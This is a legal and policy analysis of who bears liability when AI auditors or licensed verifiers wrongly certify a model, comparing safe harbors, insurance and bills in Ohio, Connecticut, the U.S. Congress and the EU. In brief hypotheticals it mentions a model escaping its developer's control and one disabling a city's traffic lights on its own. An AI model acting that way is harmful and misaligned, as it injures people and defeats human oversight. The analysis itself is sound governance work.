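The main argument for liability is that AI auditors otherwise have weak reasons to be strict. The developer typically chooses and pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for audit contracts can turn auditing into rubber-stamping. Even unpaid testers may soften their criticism because they need the developer's permission to test its next model.

Auditors' need to protect their reputations is supposed to counter this, but Langenbucher doubts that it will do so reliably. New firms have little reputation to lose and may win clients by being lenient, while established audit firms may also want to sell consulting to the companies they audit. An injured outsider has no such relationship with the developer, and the developer can't bargain away the outsider's right to sue.

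Ramakrishnan thinks the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating their own models and disclosing what they find, so he wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to make sure developers do both. This is a further reason to care about the quality of outside checks, since an auditor that profits from overlooking problems would be a poor substitute for those bodies or experts.

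The usual objection is that liability would deter people from auditing AI. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) gives the example of an auditor that approves the AI in a self-driving car, which then causes an accident. It warns that very few people would conduct audits if their responsibility were too heavy, and suggests exemptions or insurance. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors typically have far less capital than developers or insurers, and may face liability out of proportion to their fees and their actual contribution to the harm. Auditors might then turn down the riskiest systems, where independent assessment is most valuable.

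The mismatch could be large. In a hypothetical case, an auditor charges $500,000, and there is a 1 percent chance that it carelessly passes a model that goes on to cause a $1 billion loss. The expected harm is $10 million. If the auditor has only $20 million in assets, it is judgment-proof for the other $980 million, and its expected payment is 1 percent of $20 million, or $200,000.

This weakens the auditor's reasons to be careful. Suppose it could halve the risk by spending another $1 million on tests. That would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the auditor only $100,000, so on these figures it would not run the tests. An auditor able to pay in full would need a fee above $10 million, even before the cost of the audit. Sharing the damages with the developer helps, but not enough. If the auditor bore 30 percent, the share the jury assigned to the blood bank association in *Snyder*,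 its expected payment would still be $3 million, six times the fee.

At a fee of $500,000, any auditor with more than $50 million in assets would lose money on the job, while one with $20 million would still come out ahead. Liability on its own might therefore drive away the auditors best able to compensate victims and leave those with the least to lose. (A small auditor might also refuse, since a 1 percent chance of ruin is unpleasant even when the average looks fine.)

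These figures are for a catastrophe. If the careless pass injured one hospital patient at a cost of $2 million, the expected payment would be $20,000, which the fee could easily cover. So the objection is strong for extreme harms but fairly weak for the kind of injury in *Hanberry*. An AI auditor that raised this objection in court would need figures, which the plumbing association lacked, and would have to show which kind of harm it feared.

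Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbors, which would protect auditors from some liability if they follow established best practices, disclose problems responsibly and avoid misusing sensitive information. In a dispute, auditors would have to show that they had met these conditions. The protection would also cover testers whom a developer might otherwise punish by suspending their accounts. It should not create a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit was supposed to cover.

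Their example of the danger is a developer that sues over an honest but damaging report. Protecting auditors from such suits seems easy to justify. Protecting them from suits by injured patients is harder to justify, since the patients had no say in the audit. In practice, a safe harbor for auditors who followed best practices might not differ much from ordinary negligence, except that the profession or a regulator would define careful work in advance instead of a jury deciding afterward. An auditor that skipped a required test would be unprotected under either rule.

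### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Several proposals would rely on competition and licensing to keep private verifiers honest. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets". Governments would license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. Developers could switch between regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency and might invent better methods, including ones that use AI. This approach is attractive because private specialists can probably keep up with the technology better than an agency writing fixed rules.

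Ball builds on this idea but makes it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to set standards and audit developers once a year. Certified developers would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose operator does not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He also worries that, without such a scheme, juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards.

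Ball has a clever answer to lenient certifiers. If the commission finds a certifier negligent, it can revoke the certifier's license, and every developer the certifier covers then loses its immunity. Even a developer with safe models therefore has a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it against a certifier that covered most of the industry. He does not discuss whether injured people could sue the certifier. In the example, both the patient and the pedestrian were victims of misuse, so his safe harbor would normally block their claims against the developer. If the certifier were immune too, the victims would usually have no claim against either, which is the gap that Brundage and colleagues warn about.

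Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks licensing cannot fix the conflict of interest. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares verifiers that developers choose to the credit-rating agencies that competed for issuers' business before the 2008 financial crisis. To catch every lenient verifier, a government would need the technical expertise that it turned to private verifiers for lack of. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers verify them. Insurers could hire the same specialists, but they would lose money if they underestimated a risk. They could also monitor the developer throughout the policy and reassess it after a major change, such as a new training run, which would help with the problem of outdated certificates.

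Supporters of private verification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, the company in *Hempstead*, as a success. Weil, however, thinks it earned its authority while it answered to the fire insurers who backed it when it began in 1894. They needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but he argues that this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they demand serious testing. Much of the risk from advanced AI falls on outsiders instead. *Hempstead* is a partial counterexample to his argument about buyers, since the injured man worked at the apartment complex and there is no sign that he chose the extinguisher. Even so, buyers of an AI model have much less reason to worry about harm to outsiders than buyers of an extinguisher have to worry about an explosion.

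An insurer covering the full $1 billion would have to charge at least the $10 million in the earlier calculation, but it would charge the developer, which is much more likely than a small auditor to be able to afford it. A developer could lower its premium by making its model safer or easier to evaluate. Weil also thinks insurers don't need decades of loss data, because they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any. They could start with cautious prices based on a model's abilities and test results.

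Weil accepts that insurance has limits for extreme risks. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. An insurer would be as judgment-proof as the small auditor, so regulators could learn little about such risks from its premium. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, while the government monitored the dangers that premiums don't reflect. He also suggests making all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and awarding punitive damages after near misses.

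Liability insurance also pays only when the developer is liable. If the pedestrian could not prove which model her attacker had used, the insurer would pay nothing. A broad safe harbor for developers would remove much of the insurer's reason to check their models carefully.

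## What bills and statutes say about wrong AI certificates

Like Ball, most lawmakers who have taken up similar ideas have left open whether injured people could sue a licensed certifier. These lawmakers would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to check AI systems or developers against safety standards. If an IVO approves a dangerous system, who pays depends on how far its certificate protects the developer in court, what the IVO could lose, and whether the people who were hurt can sue it.

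Under California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, private bodies would have certified AI models. As first proposed, the certificate would have shielded developers from some claims for injury and property damage. The bill failed, but the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* has a similar design. Connecticut has passed a law. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot program for IVOs, replacing a version in Public Act 26-15.

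The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the bill, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. In the EU, the AI Act of 2024 is already law and requires notified bodies like TÜV Rheinland to certify some high-risk AI systems.

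| Scheme | Who approves the verifier | Who must use one | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 | The state attorney general | Nobody | A bill of the 2025–2026 session, which lapses if not enacted by the session's end |
| Connecticut pilot | The consumer protection commissioner, for up to five IVOs | Nobody | Law, running from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Department | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A bill, since revised |
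| EU AI Act | National authorities | Makers of some high-risk systems | Law, with its main high-risk rules delayed |

### How far a certificate protects the developer

Ohio's bill would protect developers the most. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage caused by an AI system, the court would presume the defendant not liable if a licensed IVO had verified the system against the risk that led to the harm. The plaintiff could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". She would have to prove that the defendant acted intentionally, willfully or recklessly, or failed in its dealings with the IVO, for instance by misleading it, hiding a newly discovered risk or ignoring a correction it had ordered. She would also have to prove that this conduct was a proximate cause of her injury, meaning one direct enough to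 count in law.

The list does not include ordinary carelessness by the developer or the IVO. The auditor in the earlier example skipped its test for instructions hidden in documents. If it had been an Ohio IVO licensed for that risk, the developer could still rely on the certificate, as long as the developer had been honest with the auditor and not reckless. The equivalent in Hanberry's case would be the seal on her shoes protecting the importer from her lawsuit. The hospital could probably use the presumption too, since the bill refers only to "the defendant" without specifying which defendants it protects.

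Connecticut's certificate protects a developer much less in court than Ohio's. According to OLR (2026), the state legislature's research office, evidence of verification is admissible in a private suit over personal injury or property damage only if the harm falls within what the state approved the IVO to verify. A developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. Because the certificate is only evidence, a jury could give it little weight if the injured patient responded that the IVO had skipped a test, whereas in Ohio the same response would not overcome the presumption.

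A Connecticut developer can't use its certificate when the attorney general or a state agency takes enforcement action against it. IVOs in the pilot may also verify that a model protects people's privacy, but the certificate is admissible only in suits over injury or property damage, so it would not help in a private lawsuit about privacy. A developer's main reason to join the pilot may therefore be to reassure its customers.

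The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains no liability shield for developers. It would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on them concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. But it preserved "generally applicable" state laws that do not target AI developers, which should include the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. People hurt by a model could still have sued the company that made it, and the company could have offered a favorable IVO report as evidence that it had taken care.

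On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill and promised the full text later, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version does not override stronger state laws and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. States would then be free to demand stricter audits than Congress does, and state claims against developers would even more clearly survive.

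### What a verifier loses by being wrong

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would work somewhat like a financial auditor. At least every six months, it would report to the Commerce Department and the developer on whether the developer's safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate. The partner in charge would have to sign a certification that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. The developer would then publish a redacted copy of the report.

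The bill also addresses two of the weaknesses of AI certificates. An IVO would have to describe in its report any limits on its access. If new information or a change to the model showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report. It could hire subcontractors for parts of the work but would remain fully responsible for the assessment. In cases that reached court, these duties would give judges a much clearer standard of careful work than AI auditing has now.

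The penalties are less evenly spread. The bill forbids an IVO to "knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission", which does not cover carelessness. Its fines for breaking the verification rules, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply only to developers. For an IVO, the bill's main punishment is losing its license, though a verifier that lied to the Commerce Department might still face prosecution under the general federal law on false statements.

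The three American schemes differ in how easily that can happen:

- Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department must revoke the license if models that the IVO verified did not have their catastrophic risks adequately under control. The IVO can keep it by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not carrying it out.
- In Ohio, the attorney general must revoke the license if a verified system causes a material harm of the type that the IVO was meant to prevent, however careful the IVO was. But the attorney general may first give it a chance to cure the problem if the public interest requires this.
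- In Connecticut, the commissioner may suspend or revoke approval after such a harm, but only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's program. Other grounds include a misleading verification process.

Ohio's rule is a kind of strict liability, except that the IVO loses its license and the victim gets nothing. If an IVO had verified 200 systems and lost its license because one of them injured somebody, the developers of the other 199 would probably lose their presumption for later injuries, because it depends on verification by a licensed IVO. As in Ball's scheme, this risk gives developers a reason to avoid lax verifiers, but it also gives an attorney general a strong reason to offer the IVO a chance to cure. Revocation would not help the injured person in court, since the IVO still had its license when she was hurt.

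Fathom, an organization that supports independent verification, praised the original FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a verifier's license when its work fails in practice. The threat of revocation should matter most for small and medium-sized harms. If an Ohio IVO's license is worth $30 million in future profits, a single $2 million injury could cost the IVO all $30 million, far more than a court would make it pay in damages.

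The threat of revocation is much too weak for catastrophes. In the earlier example, an auditor could spend $1 million on tests that would halve a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss. The tests would reduce the auditor's own expected loss from revocation only from $300,000 to $150,000, so they would still not be worth their cost to the auditor. A license can't be worth more to a firm than the profits it brings in, so revoking one has roughly the same limit as suing a company with few assets.

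The EU AI Act goes further than the American texts by allowing fines on the certifiers themselves. A notified body that breaches its main obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). The authorities can also suspend or withdraw the body's designation.

### Whether an injured person can sue the verifier

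Ohio's bill has no clause on lawsuits against IVOs. Ordinary tort law usually still applies where a statute doesn't address a claim, so the patient could try to use Section 311 or Section 324A. But the IVO might argue that the presumption protects it too, because it would be the defendant in a suit over an injury "caused by an artificial intelligence model". If that argument succeeded, the patient would have to prove that the IVO had been at least reckless, because the other grounds for rebutting the presumption concern how a company treated its IVO.

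That last point is also the best argument against the IVO's reading, because asking whether an IVO misled itself or ignored its own corrections makes little sense. This suggests that the drafters were thinking of developers and of businesses that use AI. Still, a court that followed the literal wording could leave the patient with no negligence claim against the developer, the hospital or the IVO. Brundage and colleagues warned about this liability gap, and the Ohio legislature could close it by naming the defendants that the presumption covers.

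OLR's analysis of the Connecticut pilot describes no immunity for IVOs and no special right to sue them, so ordinary tort law probably applies there as well. Two requirements of the pilot might help a plaintiff. IVOs must require developers to participate in a way that is transparent to the public, which makes it easier to show that someone relied on a certificate. They must also have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or operating environment, and an IVO that ignored its own procedures would have trouble claiming that it took reasonable care. It might instead claim immunity as a body acting under government authority, which Pollock treated as a separate category in *Snyder*, but state approval alone may not be enough.

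If Connecticut's evidence rule makes the certificate admissible only in suits over personal injury or property damage, then on a literal reading the trading company that lost $3 million to false invoices could not show the court the statement it had relied on. This might defeat the company's claim even if it had received the IVO's report directly and so belonged to the limited group in Section 552.

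The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, addresses the IVO's liability, and its July text mostly favors the IVO. It would make a licensed IVO immune from all claims under federal or state law for losses resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

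Smaller harms therefore seem to fall outside the immunity. The injured hospital patient could still sue under state law, although she would have trouble showing that the hospital reasonably relied on a report about catastrophic risk when it let the model manage prescriptions. The threshold also has the strange effect of protecting an IVO when more people are hurt. If a model acting on its own disables a city's traffic lights and 40 people are badly hurt, they could probably sue a careless IVO, but if 60 are hurt, none of them could. Even with 40 injured, the IVO might claim immunity by arguing that the accident came from a risk that could have hurt more than 50.

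The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. Recklessness does not meet this standard. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed its legal obligations cannot be guilty of willful misconduct. Someone who lost only property would have no claim, even if the IVO had lied.

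Under the FRONTIER Act, a plaintiff could not demand the IVO's documents until the judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss the case. The plaintiff would have to allege deliberate wrongdoing before then, perhaps relying only on a redacted report, whereas Hanberry did not need to know what testing Hearst had done. The Commerce Department would hold unredacted reports, but these would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

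There is a reasonable case for protecting small verifiers from claims over catastrophes, and victims could still sue the developer, which the bill does not protect. But the immunity is much broader than Brundage and colleagues' safe harbor for auditors who follow best practices. Under the bill, even a careless IVO is immune if it held a license at the time of the assessment. A developer that had paid the victims apparently could not recover a share from the IVO either.

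The bill also requires a wider group of developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. These auditors do not need an IVO license, but without one they would have no immunity. It is less clear whether an IVO's subcontractors would have immunity. The bill puts them "in the place of" the IVO when it describes their duties, but the immunity clause mentions only licensed IVOs.

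Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still relies on IVOs, but they do not mention the immunity. If it remains, the bill's new respect for state law would do little to help victims of a catastrophe hold a careless verifier liable. They also describe two rival bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would use IVOs too, while the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Congress has passed none of these bills, so those auditors will presumably start work under ordinary tort law.

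The EU AI Act leaves compensation to national law, so an injured person's chances against a notified body may vary from country to country, as they did in the breast implant cases. Article 31 makes it more likely that a successful plaintiff would be paid, because it requires a notified body to carry appropriate liability insurance for its assessments, unless its national government assumes the liability or is directly responsible for the assessment. None of the three American schemes has a similar requirement for IVOs.

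This protection covers only some high-risk AI systems. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Makers of most other high-risk systems assess their own. The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the EU has moved to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 31 also sets no minimum amount of insurance, so a notified body with a small policy could still be unable to pay the damages from a large accident.
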